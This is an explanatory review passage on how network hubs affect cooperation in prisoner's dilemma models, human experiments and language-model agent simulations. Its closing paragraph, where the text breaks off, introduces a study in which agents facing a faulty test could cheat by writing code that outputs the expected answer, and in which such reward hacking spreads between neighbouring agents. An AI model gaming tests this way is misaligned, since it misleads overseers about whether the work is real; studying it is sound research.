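| Hub to hub | 2.5 |
| Hub to leaf | 3 |
| Leaf to leaf | 2.8 |

The leaf-to-leaf value comes from Allen and colleagues' formula for hubs with two players between them. They give 3 for that case, but solving their equations for large stars gives 2.8.

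Joining the stars lets a cooperating star compete with a defecting one. Suppose the hubs are linked, each hub has five leaves, b = 3 and c = 1, and everyone in one star cooperates while everyone in the other defects. If the cooperating hub gives up its strategy, its leaves, which earn 2 each, compete with the defecting hub, which averages 0.5. If the defecting hub gives up its strategy, its leaves, which earn nothing, compete with the cooperating hub, which averages 1.5. Cooperators have the higher payoff in both contests.

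The critical ratio is still well above 1 because a lone cooperator must first take over its own star, where defecting leaves earn more than cooperating ones.

The critical ratio is higher when the stars differ in size. For two stars linked at their hubs, it rises from 2.5 to about 4.5 if one has ten times as many leaves as the other.

Degrees alone do not determine the critical ratio. A single swap of links, like the one in the earlier 13-player example, can replace a go-between with a direct link between the hubs. On large stars, this lowers the critical ratio from 3 to about 2.5, although every player keeps the same number of neighbours. A go-between also obstructed cooperation under strong imitation.

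### More hubs can help or hurt

Fotouhi and colleagues also placed several stars in a ring by linking neighbouring hubs. With m large stars, the critical ratio is

(3m − 1) / (2m − 2).

It falls from 2 with three stars to 1.75 with five, and approaches 1.5 as more stars are added. Allen and colleagues obtained the same formula when every hub is linked to every other hub. The number of hubs therefore affects the outcome here, but each new hub also brings its own leaves.

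Adding hubs that share the same followers has the opposite effect. Fotouhi and colleagues call a network a rich club when its hubs are all linked to each other and to every low-degree player. A single rich club never favours cooperation, however many hubs it has. Two large clubs joined by one link between their hubs do favour it, but the critical ratio rises from 2.5 with one hub per club to 6.5 with two and 18.5 with five. Cooperation is easier to favour when hubs have separate followers, as in the strong-imitation calculations for two hubs.

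These ratios are a poor guide to how often cooperation wins. For a ring of five stars with 20 leaves each, the predicted critical ratio is 1.84. Fotouhi and colleagues varied b by up to 10 per cent either side of this ratio and ran a million simulations for each value. The probability that cooperation took over stayed within about 1.5 per cent of its neutral value, which is 1/105 for a network of this size.

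### Why the hub decided the outcome under strong imitation

On the five-leaf star under proportional imitation, the hub's initial strategy nearly always won. Under neutral drift, the hub is influential but does not decide the outcome. Allen and colleagues show that a strategy's probability of taking over then equals its initial share of the network, with each player weighted by its number of links. The hub has as many links as all the leaves together, so it accounts for half the total weight.

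| Start on the five-leaf star | Cooperation wins under strong imitation | Cooperation wins under neutral drift |
|---|---|---|
| Only the hub cooperates | never | 50% |
| The hub and two leaves cooperate | always | 70% |
| The hub and four leaves cooperate | always | 90% |
| Only the hub defects | never | 50% |

Weak selection changes the percentages only slightly.

The two results rest on several different assumptions, including how players update their strategies. Under proportional imitation, a cooperating hub with enough cooperating leaves never switches to defection, but under death-birth updating any cooperator might, because a player who gives up a strategy may copy any neighbour.

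The death-birth rule also ignores a player's own payoff, which matters even when selection is weak. If players compare their total payoff with a neighbour's, the hub's high total counts again, and a large star favours cooperation when b is more than three times c, as the previous section noted. Adding up payoffs would not help cooperation under the death-birth rule, because each leaf plays only one game and the hub's payoff is irrelevant. Stronger selection would only increase the advantage of the defecting leaves.

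The starting conditions also differ. Exact theory starts with one cooperator in the whole population, which is too few for the star under strong imitation too.

*Doubly heterogeneous networks facilitate the emergence of collective cooperation* (Meng, Cornelius and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point about larger networks. Simulations in which half the players initially cooperate, such as those of Santos and Pacheco, found more cooperation on scale-free networks than on regular ones. Calculations for a single cooperator under weak selection found that scale-free networks needed a higher benefit-to-cost ratio than regular ones. These findings are compatible because they concern different quantities and different starting conditions.

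### How often hubs reconsider

Standard death-birth updating gives every player the same chance of updating, but Meng and colleagues let some players update more often than others. On a double star, a lone cooperator's strategy usually takes over in the four stages described earlier: one hub, that hub's leaves, the other hub and the remaining leaves. Cooperation is vulnerable while either hub's leaves are still switching, because a hub that updates too soon may copy a leaf that still defects. Leaves can copy only their hub, so once the hub starts to cooperate, each leaf switches the next time it updates. If the hub has five leaves, the chance that all five switch before the hub updates again depends on how often the hub updates. The table gives this chance, along with the critical ratio from Meng and colleagues' formula for a double star with five leaves per hub.

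| How often each hub updates | All five leaves copy the hub first | Critical b/c |
|---|---|---|
| One-sixth as often as a leaf | 70% | 1.55 |
| As often as a leaf | 17% | 2.85 |
| Six times as often as a leaf | 0.2% | 5.84 |

When hubs update slowly, each star is more likely to consist entirely of cooperators or entirely of defectors, because the hub has more time to convert its leaves. This does not favour cooperators by itself, since defecting hubs also have more time, but a cooperating star has higher payoffs than a defecting star when the two compete. When hubs update quickly, strategies stay mixed within each star, and defecting leaves have the advantage.

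The same pattern appeared on networks of 100 players with six neighbours on average. When everyone updated equally often, scale-free networks needed the highest benefit-to-cost ratio of the four network types Meng and colleagues tested. When each player's update rate was inversely proportional to its degree, scale-free networks needed the lowest ratio, below 6. When the rate was proportional to degree, the disadvantage of scale-free networks grew.

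On regular networks, different distributions of update rates hardly changed the critical ratio. Meng and colleagues also used an optimisation algorithm to find the best rates for scale-free networks. It lowered the update rates of players with many neighbours and generally raised those of players with few.

Networks can also change during the game. Meng and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks with changing links generally supported more cooperation than comparable fixed ones. According to *Temporality modulates the effect of network heterogeneity* (2026), this advantage depends on how long a single cooperator's strategy needs to take over. Very heterogeneous networks speed up takeover within each of the subnetworks that make up the changing network, so changing links help cooperation more on these networks than on homogeneous ones.

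### Hubs that trust their own experience

A hub can also keep its strategy for longer by giving more weight to its own experience when it updates. In *Dynamical heterogeneity reverses structural suppression of cooperation*, Wang (2026) models players who can differ in how many neighbours they consult before updating and in how much weight, from 0 to almost 1, they give to their own strategy and payoff. At a weight of 0.5, a player keeps its strategy about half the time. Death-birth updating is the special case in which players consult every neighbour and give their own experience no weight.

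Consulting more neighbours helps cooperation because it makes those neighbours compete with each other. If a player consults only one neighbour and ignores its own experience, payoffs have no effect because there is nothing to compare. For a hub with 20 neighbours, consulting two produces 53 per cent as much competition as consulting all of them, and consulting five produces 84 per cent. Wang found that, for a fixed total amount of information, cooperation on scale-free networks needed a lower benefit-to-cost ratio when hubs consulted more neighbours than other players did.

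If low-degree players already give their own experience a high weight, increasing the weight hubs give theirs first makes cooperation harder and then makes it easier. Cooperation probably becomes harder at first because a player who considers its own payoff competes directly with its neighbours, and a cooperator does badly in that comparison because its neighbours receive the benefit it provides. At high weights, hubs rarely switch strategy, much like the slow hubs of Meng and colleagues. On regular networks, the distribution of these weights among players made no difference.

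Wang looked for the same pattern among 464,853 developers on the software platform GitHub, defining hubs as the 5 per cent with the most collaborators. Wang estimated how much weight a hub gave its own experience from how consistently it behaved and how often it rejected outsiders' proposed changes. Developers counted as consulting neighbours on a given day if they starred their neighbours' projects or reviewed their code. Working on someone else's project counted as cooperation.

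| Hub's estimated weight on its own experience | Neighbours' cooperation if the hub consulted none | Neighbours' cooperation if the hub consulted some |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.327 | 0.444 |
| High | 0.375 | 0.544 |

When the comparisons also accounted for activity and number of collaborators, only the hub's own-experience measure remained a reliable predictor. The data are observational, so they do not establish that steadier hubs caused their neighbours to cooperate. Developers may choose to work with steady maintainers, and the measure of rejected changes could reflect the quality of the proposals a project receives.

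### Protection without many links

A player can keep its strategy for a long time without having many neighbours. Chowdhury finds a similar effect on networks where some contacts are much stronger than others. In this model, a player reproduces first and its offspring then replaces a neighbour. Cooperators compete directly with the neighbours they help, and weak selection never favours cooperation on a regular network with equal contacts.

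Contacts of unequal strength can overcome this on a line of just six players. With suitable strengths, the line divides into two groups of three, each with one player whom others rarely replace and two followers who quickly take on that player's strategy. Once one group cooperates and the other defects, cooperators earn about b − c and defectors about 0, so the groups compete much as the two joined stars do. As the contrast between strong and weak contacts grows, the critical ratio approaches 1.

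On the five-player line described earlier, the ratio always exceeded 7 because, without a sixth player, one of the groups has only two members and neither is protected. A cooperator that starts there must first replace the other member of its pair. Chowdhury proves that suitable contact strengths exist for every network of at least six players with a path that visits everyone once. The protection slows evolution, however, because players are almost always replaced by others with the same strategy.

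No player on the line has more than two neighbours, so the protected players are not hubs by degree. Under weak selection, a cooperator benefits from a position where its strategy can spread to a group before anyone replaces it. A hub provides such a position only if it changes strategy slowly enough for its neighbours to copy it.

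## Do people on heterogeneous networks behave as the model says?

In the largest experiment on this question, people did not behave as the model says. *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) reports on 1,229 people who played the weak prisoner's dilemma, about half of them on a square lattice and the rest on a network with hubs. Cooperation was low on both. Participants reacted to their neighbours' moves, but the researchers found no sign that participants copied neighbours who earned more, which is how hubs spread their strategies in the model.

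### A lattice and a network with hubs

The participants were final-year students at 42 high schools in the Spanish region of Aragón, and they all played online at the same time. The researchers randomly assigned 625 students to a lattice, where everyone had four neighbours, and 604 to a heterogeneous network, where players had between 2 and 16. In each round, players chose one of two colours, which stood for cooperation and defection, and the choice applied to all their neighbours. The instructions never used those names for the colours. Two cooperators earned 7 points each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and all other payoffs were 0. This is the weak prisoner's dilemma with T of about 1.43. Players earned real money for their points.

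Players kept the same neighbours for the first 51 rounds. They then played 59 control rounds, in which each player had as many neighbours as before but the software reshuffled them every round.

| | Lattice | Heterogeneous network |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 625 | 604 |
| Neighbours per player | 4 | 2 to 16 |
| Average cooperation, fixed neighbours | 36.8% | 40.5% |
| Average cooperation, reshuffled neighbours | 29.2% | 32.2% |

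These averages come from *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026), which reran the experiment with language models as players.

With fixed neighbours, cooperation fell quickly from about 60 to about 40 per cent on both networks, then declined slowly towards 30. Santos and Pacheco's simulations had produced more than 80 per cent cooperation on Barabási–Albert networks at this value of T.

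Cooperation was 3.7 percentage points higher on the heterogeneous network, which Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues attribute to a slightly higher starting level. The gap was almost as large when neighbours were reshuffled, so lasting links to hubs probably explain little of it. The researchers report a test that found no difference between the two groups, but its published values fit a comparison of about 27 histogram bars, not of 1,229 people. The gap would be about four standard errors if the participants had acted independently, but they were reacting to one another, and with only one network of each kind, nobody can separate a small network effect from chance. The data do rule out a difference nearly as large as the one in the simulations.

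The control rounds are harder to interpret because the players were already experienced, and cooperation started at the low level it had reached before. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) analysed an experiment that avoided this problem by using separate groups for fixed and changing neighbours. It had 400 players on small lattices, and cooperation was similar in both kinds of group.

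### Players with many neighbours

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between a player's degree and how often that player cooperated. Among players with few neighbours, cooperation may have fallen slightly as degree rose, mainly in the control rounds.

The experiment had too few hubs to show much about them. The degree distribution the researchers used implies that more than half of the 604 players had only two neighbours, and that about 17 had ten or more. The error bars for these well-connected players were wide. The largest hub had only 16 neighbours, compared with 60 or more for the hubs in simulated networks.

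The researchers also let the hubs choose their own moves. Their result shows that a network with hubs does not by itself produce cooperation, which agrees with the claim that the number of hubs is not enough. It does not show what would have happened if all the hubs had cooperated or all had defected.

### Reacting to moves instead of payoffs

Participants' choices depended on their own last move and on how many of their neighbours had cooperated, a pattern researchers call moody conditional cooperation. On the heterogeneous network, players who had just cooperated did so again about 48 per cent of the time if no neighbour had cooperated, and about 60 per cent of the time if all had. Those who had just defected cooperated about 30 per cent of the time, whatever their neighbours had done. On the lattice, players who had just defected were less likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours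 had, which suggests some were exploiting cooperative neighbours.

At these rates, a hub has very little influence. Suppose a player has two neighbours, a hub and someone who cooperates 40 per cent of the time. The rates imply that, in the long run, the player cooperates about 40 per cent of the time if the hub always cooperates and about 38 per cent if it always defects. Under proportional imitation on a star, by contrast, a defecting hub eventually turns every leaf into a defector.

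The rates are averages over participants who varied widely in how often they cooperated. A few did so in more than 70 per cent of rounds and many in fewer than 20 per cent, so some may have responded to a hub much more strongly than average.

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues also found that the differences in payoff per link that players saw around them did not predict their next move. In *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* (2014), Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues looked for payoff-based copying in three lattice experiments, including this one. Participants' moves matched their best-paid neighbour's move from the previous round between 63 and 76 per cent of the time. With only two possible moves, many matches happen by chance. The number of matches was similar when the researchers randomly swapped the players' positions in the data, so that nobody could have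 been copying these neighbours.

In one of the three experiments, players seemed more likely to switch when a neighbour who had made the opposite move earned more. Simulated moody conditional cooperators, who ignore payoffs, produced the same pattern. Simulated players who copied higher-earning neighbours did not reproduce moody conditional cooperation. The experiments lasted far fewer rounds than the simulations of large networks, so cooperation may not have reached a stable level. But the models also specify how players change strategy from one round to the next, which the researchers could test directly.

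Four of the researchers behind the 2012 experiment had already modelled this behaviour. In *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012), they simulated a mixture of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators, based on an earlier, smaller experiment. The level of cooperation was the same on very different networks as in a well-mixed population. The model did not predict the slow decline in cooperation after the first rounds, which Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues think occurred because some conditional cooperators gave up and became defectors.

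Other rules may fit the same data. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) models the participants as weighing their own gain against a wish to conform.

### What participants could see of a hub's income

Even participants who wanted to copy rich neighbours could not see how much a hub earned in total. To hide how many neighbours each player had, the software showed a neighbour's earnings divided by that neighbour's degree and multiplied by the viewer's own degree.

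Suppose a cooperating hub has 16 neighbours, 12 of whom cooperate, so it earns 84 points. One of the other four is a defector with two cooperating neighbours, who earns 20. If the defector compared accumulated payoffs, they would sometimes copy the hub. However, the defector's screen would show the hub earning only 84/16 × 2 = 10.5 points, about half the defector's own payoff.

The display therefore matched the averaged-payoff version of the model, in which cooperation nearly dies out on Barabási–Albert networks at this value of T, so low cooperation in the experiment is only weak evidence against the accumulated-payoff version. The stronger evidence is that participants did not seem to use the payoff information they had.

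A later experiment found that people do react to their neighbours' earnings. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, placed 144 people in groups of 16 on lattices where everyone had four neighbours. Eighty saw their neighbours' moves and earnings, and the other 64 saw only the moves. Cooperation fell from about 50 to about 30 per cent in both treatments, but those who saw earnings were more likely to switch to the move of a better-paid neighbour, especially when the difference in pay was large. They note that this switching might be explained by deliberate imitation or by an emotional reaction to being paid less.

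Defectors usually earned more in this experiment, so copying successful neighbours mostly meant defecting. On a heterogeneous network where players can see total earnings, the richest neighbour might be a cooperating hub, and copying it could favour cooperation, but neither experiment tested this.

People may also have good reasons not to copy a hub. *Direct reciprocity and model-predictive rationality explain network reciprocity over social ties* argues that imitation makes little sense when a successful neighbour has a different number of neighbours and those neighbours behave differently. A player with two links who copies a cooperating hub's strategy does not gain the links that gave the hub its high payoff.

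### When fixed networks might help people cooperate

Cooperation may also have been low because the payoffs were not generous enough. In 2014, Rand and colleagues proposed that fixed networks support human cooperation when the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeds the number of neighbours, the condition that exact theory gives for large regular networks. For games other than the donation game, Grujić and Lenaerts calculate the ratio as

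(T + R − P − S) / (T + P − R − S).

| Experiment | Ratio | Neighbours | Condition met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 players on 4 × 4 lattices | 3 | 4 | no |
| 169 players on a 13 × 13 lattice | 5.7 | 8 | no |
| 625 players on a 25 × 25 lattice | 5.7 | 4 | yes |
| 144 players on 4 × 4 lattices (Grujić and Lenaerts) | 5 | 4 | yes |

*Direct reciprocity and model-predictive rationality explain network reciprocity over social ties* points out that most early experiments did not meet the condition, and that later ones which did found more cooperation. But cooperation was low on the 2012 lattice even though it met the condition. Grujić and Lenaerts also chose their payoffs to meet it, and observed 30 to 40 per cent cooperation when they had expected 45 to 60. Meeting the condition is therefore not always enough, although a ratio much higher than the number of neighbours might still help.

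The 2012 heterogeneous network also met the condition on average, with a mean of about three neighbours per player. If the condition applied to each player separately, the hubs would not meet it, because a player with 16 neighbours would need a ratio above 16.

### People and programs with fixed strategies

Experimenters have to control one player's behaviour to find out whether it causes others to cooperate. Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, did this in a ten-round public goods game. Each network had 24 positions, and each position had five neighbours. In one series of experiments, a computer played four positions and contributed either everything or nothing in every round. Almost every human player was linked to exactly one of these four. The human players did not know that a computer was playing.

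People linked directly to the computer players contributed more when those players always contributed everything and less when they always contributed nothing. This happened whether or not these neighbours were linked to one another.

In another series, Suri and Watts placed the four fully contributing computer players in two adjacent pairs, so that some people had two of them as neighbours and others had none. People with two such neighbours contributed more than people with none, but less than people with one had contributed in the earlier series. Suri and Watts suggest that too much generosity invites free riding. People two steps away from the computer players contributed no more than people in the same positions had in all-human games.

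All positions had the same degree, so this was not a test of hubs, but it suggests how a hub might influence people. Four players with five neighbours each were enough to reach 20 people, and a single hub with 20 neighbours could reach as many. If influence stops after one step, the hub's behaviour would affect those 20 people but would not spread through the rest of the network as it does in the model.

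Some people keep cooperating without being told to. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017), 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games with randomly chosen partners over 20 weekdays. In the first week, players began defecting earlier and earlier in each game, but then this trend stopped. About 40 per cent of players consistently cooperated for as long as their partner did. They earned less than the others every day from the second day on, but did not change their behaviour.

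Unlike the committed cooperators in the models, these players retaliated when a partner defected. This gave selfish players a reason to cooperate until near the end of a game. A learning model fitted by Mao and colleagues predicts that a large enough minority of such players can sustain cooperation permanently. But with random partners, none of these players has a central position, so the outcome depends on how many of them there are.

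Computer players can also change who is connected to whom. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, ran a public goods game with 1,024 people in 64 networks and added bots to some of the networks. When the bots intervened in people's choice of partners, cooperation rose from 60.4 per cent to 79.4 per cent over the game. This worked better than the other bot strategies they tried. The bots used only local information and raised cooperation by rearranging links, which the models of cooperating hubs keep fixed.

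## Do AI agents on networks follow their hubs?

In the experiments with people, nobody controlled what the hubs did. Hubs are easier to control when the players are AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses each move, because the researcher can write the hubs' instructions. In *NetworkGames*, Qiu (2025) gave a network's hubs either friendly or ambitious personalities and found more than twice as much cooperation when the hubs were friendly. But much of that difference comes from the hubs' own moves, and the results do not show whether the hubs influenced how the other players treated each other.

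### Hubs with assigned personalities

Qiu placed 50 agents on a Barabási–Albert network with 96 links. Each agent ran on Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, with a prompt describing one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. Every agent played a prisoner's dilemma with each of its neighbours, using the payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

The five best-connected agents counted as hubs. In the baseline, every agent had a randomly chosen personality. In the other two versions, the five hubs shared one personality and the other 45 agents had random ones. The prompt for the "prosocial" hubs listed "harmony and cooperation" among their values, so it came close to telling them to cooperate. The prompt for the "rational" hubs described natural leaders who pursue success and efficiency.

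| Hubs' personality | Average cooperation | Cooperation at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 43.8% | 53.1% |
| Prosocial | 67.5% | 68.8% |
| Rational | 28.0% | 19.8% |

All three versions had the same number of hubs. Compared with the mixed network, prosocial hubs raised cooperation by about half, to 67 per cent, and rational hubs cut it by about a third, to 28 per cent. Qiu concludes that the hubs' personalities "strictly dictate" the outcome and that targeted interventions can double cooperation, but the doubling compares the two interventions with each other rather than with the mixed network.

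In most of the earlier simulations, players copy neighbours with higher payoffs. These agents instead choose each move from a prompt that gives their own personality, the payoff table, their past moves with this neighbour, the neighbour's personality type, and the share of all their neighbours who cooperated in the last round. The prompt does not mention anyone's earnings, so an agent cannot choose to imitate a hub for its high earnings. Agents also choose a separate move for each neighbour, so a hub can cooperate with one and defect against another. A hub's personality never changes, so it resembles a committed agent more than an ordinary player.

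### How much of the change comes from the hubs' own moves?

Qiu defines the cooperation rate as the share of links on which both players cooperate. Qiu gives this definition for a comparison of different networks, but the payoffs show that it must apply to the hub experiment too. If only 43.8 per cent of individual moves in the mixed network had been cooperative, players could have averaged at most about 9 points per round, but they averaged 9.5.

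This measure exaggerates the contrast, because a single defection makes a link count as uncooperative. The payoffs imply that about 80 per cent of individual moves were cooperative with prosocial hubs, 62 per cent with mixed hubs and 47 per cent with rational ones. By this count, cooperation was 1.7 times as common with prosocial hubs as with rational ones, instead of 2.4 times.

The hubs also take part in a disproportionate share of the games. Based on the usual degrees in a Barabási–Albert network of this size, the five hubs are on roughly half of the 96 links, so changing their behaviour changes the average directly, even if no other agent reacts. The table estimates how much the average could change, assuming that links between non-hubs stay at 43.8 per cent and that, unless stated otherwise, the hubs' partners keep cooperating in 62 per cent of their moves.

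| What changes | Resulting cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| Hubs always defect | 22% |
| Hubs cooperate in 22 per cent of their moves | 29% |
| Hubs always cooperate | 53% |
| Hubs always cooperate, and everyone always cooperates with them | 72% |

The 28 per cent that Qiu observed with rational hubs can therefore be explained without the hubs influencing any other agent. The second row uses the average cooperation rate of "Thinking" personalities in Qiu's separate two-player games, and it gives almost exactly the observed figure. These personalities make up half of the 16 types and include the rational hubs.

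Prosocial hubs must have influenced other agents, because the cooperation rate reached 67.5 per cent and the hubs' own moves could have raised it only to about 53 per cent. But this influence may have been limited to the hubs' own games. If the hubs' neighbours cooperated more with them and treated everyone else as before, the rate could still have reached 72 per cent (last row). The cooperation rate on links between non-hubs would show whether cooperation spread further.

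The hubs could have changed their neighbours' moves in at least two ways, the first of which is through their personality labels. In two-player games, Qiu found that agents with no personality of their own cooperated more with opponents labelled as "Feeling" types, which include the prosocial hubs, and less with "Thinking" types. Some neighbours may therefore have cooperated with the prosocial hubs because of the label rather than because of what the hubs did. The label may matter less to agents with personalities, since hiding it from them left the broad pattern of the two-player games unchanged.

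The second is the report on how many neighbours cooperated, through which a hub could influence its neighbours' games with other agents. For an agent with two neighbours, one of them a hub, the hub's move determines half of that report. When Qiu removed the report from the prompts, cooperation fell from 37–48 per cent to about 24 per cent on all four types of network tested. That is the rate expected by chance if each player cooperated about half the time, as agents did on average in the two-player games. The agents clearly respond to what their neighbours do as a group, but Qiu did not repeat the hub experiment without the report or without the labels.

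Qiu also did not place the same five personalities on randomly chosen nodes. That comparison would show whether position matters, but the overall average would again be misleading. Five randomly placed agents would be on only about 19 of the 96 links, so they would change the average less than five hubs would, even if neither group influenced anyone.

### Other runs, larger networks and other models

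Qiu repeated the experiment with two other random seeds, which changed both the network and the personalities, and on networks of 100 and 300 agents.

| Run | Mixed hubs | Prosocial hubs | Rational hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 agents, main run | 43.8% | 67.5% | 28.0% |
| 50 agents, second seed | 56.5% | 70.4% | 36.8% |
| 50 agents, third seed | 49.2% | 54.8% | 27.5% |
| 100 agents | 46.0% | 66.9% | 31.0% |
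| 300 agents | 46.2% | 61.5% | 38.8% |

The conditions rank in the same order every time, but the benefit of prosocial hubs varies widely. They raised cooperation by 24 percentage points in the main run, 14 with the second seed and only 6 with the third, where the hubs' own moves could probably account for the whole increase. Rational hubs lowered cooperation by a steadier 16 to 22 points in the 50-agent runs.

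Rational hubs reduced cooperation by only 7 points on the largest network. Qiu suggests that agents far from the hubs could form their own cooperative clusters there. The hubs were still the best-connected tenth of all agents, 30 in total, and about half of the links should still have involved a hub. Chance may also have played a part, because there was only one result for each of the larger sizes.

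Nobody has shown that the hub result holds for language models other than Llama. Qiu describes the findings as robust across models, but tested the other two, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3, only in two-player games and on networks with mixed personalities. They behaved quite differently. Gemma's "Feeling" agents cooperated in 58 per cent of moves and its "Thinking" agents in 2 per cent, so its hubs' personalities might matter even more than Llama's. On the networks, Qwen's agents cooperated with each other only about 6 per cent of the time.

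Llama cooperated in only 7 per cent of moves when Qiu removed all personality information. Cooperation in these experiments therefore depends heavily on the prompts, and the hub experiment mainly tests what happens when the best-connected agents receive prompts that are more cooperative or less cooperative.

The network's shape alone did not produce cooperation. With mixed personalities, cooperation was 6 to 10 percentage points lower on the Barabási–Albert network than on a regular network of degree 4 under all three seeds.

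### Agents in the place of human players

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues reran the large Spanish experiment with language-model agents and also found little benefit from a network with hubs. They used the original networks and payoffs, and gave the agents the same kind of information that the students had seen. They first tried nine open models on the lattice, then chose a version of Llama 4 because its average cooperation was closest to the human players'.

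With fixed neighbours, the agents cooperated 29.1 per cent of the time on the lattice and 31.4 per cent on the heterogeneous network. This gap of 2.3 percentage points was even smaller than the gap among people. When the neighbours changed every round, cooperation fell to 23.8 per cent on the lattice but rose to 36.1 per cent on the heterogeneous network. If stable groups around cooperating hubs had been supporting cooperation on the heterogeneous network, reshuffling the neighbours should have reduced it.

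As in the human experiment, the agents could not see a hub's total earnings, and nobody controlled the hubs' moves, so the rerun does not directly test hub influence.

The agents and people had similar average cooperation rates but behaved differently. People's choices depended only moderately on what their neighbours had done, whereas the agents often reacted more sharply. The agents also differed less from one another. On the lattice, the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates was 0.07 among agents and 0.17 among people.

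An average cooperation rate that matches the human one is weak evidence that agents decide as humans do. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced some of the lattice agents with players who chose at random, then measured how far the cooperation rate differed from the human one in each round. The typical error halved, from 0.098 to 0.049, when 60 per cent of the players chose at random, even though this did not make the remaining agents' decision rules human.

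A sharper reaction to neighbours could give a hub more influence over agents than it has over people. Whether that influence would help cooperation depends on how the agents react, which is likely to vary between models. The nine models produced very different levels of cooperation on the same lattice. *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (2026) reports similar contrasts in a social dilemma on networks that changed during play. When different models played together, Mistral cooperated at rates of 0.94 to 1.00 across all three types of network, including Barabási–Albert networks, while Phi-3 cooperated at rates of 0.28 to 0.37. Llama 3 cooperated at a rate of 0.97 on the Barabási–Albert networks and 0.87 on random ones. The differences between models are much larger than those between networks, so the choice of model for a hub could matter as much as its instructions.

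### Hubs in tasks without a dilemma

Other experiments have tested the influence of well-connected agents more directly, but in tasks where an agent's own interest does not conflict with that of others. In one such task, the naming game, two agents each choose a word and both do better if the words match.

In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated this game with 10,000 agents. Calling a language model for every move would have cost too much, so they used decision rules that an earlier study had extracted from four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Each rule gives the probability of choosing each of two words, based on the agent's last five encounters.

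The whole population started by agreeing on one word. The researchers then committed some agents to the other word and looked for the smallest share of committed agents that overturned the old convention in at least half of the runs. They tested eleven pairs of words in both directions. The table below shows the median results on a strongly heterogeneous network. The last column is calculated from the network's degrees.

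| Position of the committed agents | Median share of agents needed | Their share of places in encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 2.6% | about 16% |
| Random nodes | 16.0% | 16% |
| Low-degree nodes | 34.9% | about 16% |

Placing committed agents on hubs took about one-sixth as many of them as placing them at random. The last column suggests that this is because hubs take part in more encounters. Each encounter takes place on a randomly chosen link, so an agent with ten times as many neighbours takes part in ten times as many encounters. The best-connected 2.6 per cent of agents have about 55 neighbours on average, compared with 8.6 for the whole network, and fill about 16 per cent of the places in encounters, the same share as the randomly placed and low-degree groups. On a second network with fewer large hubs, the median shares of agents needed were 6.4 per cent for hubs, 12.8 per cent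 for random placement and 15.4 per cent for low-degree agents, and each group filled about 13 per cent of places.

Hubs therefore seem to have had more encounters but no more influence in each one. The results behind these medians varied widely between models and words. Some conventions collapsed without any committed agents, while a few gave way only when everyone was committed. But Passaro and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a separate test. Hubs usually settled on a word slightly earlier than other agents. Once agreement was high, this lead was almost the same when the researchers reshuffled the links before every encounter, so it came from how often hubs interacted and not from lasting ties to particular neighbours.

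A committed hub can influence other agents more easily in the naming game than in a prisoner's dilemma, because agents gain by matching the hub's word but earn more by defecting against a cooperating hub. Hubs also help either word spread, so the result supports the idea that hubs are influential, but not that they favour cooperation.

The abilities of well-connected agents can also matter. In a coordination task, *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) found that groups did better with their strongest agents on high-degree nodes than at the edge of the network. The advantage grew about sevenfold as group size increased from 8 to 50 agents. On networks with only weak hubs, the advantage was smaller at 16 agents and reversed at 32, although the reversal may have been due to chance.

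*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) appears to contradict these results. In it, agents estimated the probability that a claim was true, read a neighbour's estimate and then revised their own. Dhayalkar measured how eight small models revised their estimates and used the measurements to simulate 10,000 agents on 27 networks, including Barabási–Albert networks. After 30 rounds, the average number of links and a standard measure of network connectivity explained almost none of the variation in the group's average belief.

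The models' own tendencies mattered much more than the network. Some models moved towards believing a claim whether it was true or false, and these small shifts added up. In groups of 12 live agents, changing the network moved the final average belief in false claims by at most 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. The networks included a star, so even an extreme hub made little difference to the average outcome for these models.

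Committed agents did little to persuade the others either. When Dhayalkar made up to 10 per cent of the simulated agents firmly believe the claim was true, the average belief moved by at most 0.15. But the committed agents did prevent agreement. With Llama 3.1 8B, the share of runs that ended in consensus fell from 100 per cent to zero.

The two studies conflict less than the title *Network Topology Does Not Matter* suggests. Dhayalkar compared whole networks and different numbers of committed agents, but did not compare placing those agents on hubs with placing them elsewhere. Controlling a network's hubs can matter even if the network's shape has little effect on the average outcome when nobody controls them. Dhayalkar's committed minority also never exceeded 10 per cent, whereas in the naming game the threshold for randomly placed committed agents was typically 16 per cent. The tasks differ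 too much for that threshold to carry over exactly, but 10 per cent may have been too small to show the effect a larger minority could have.

### Cheating that spreads between neighbours

Agents can also pick up harmful behaviour from their neighbours. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. An agent could submit honest code and fail, report the fault, or cheat by writing code that produced the answer the test required. The instructions forbade cheating.

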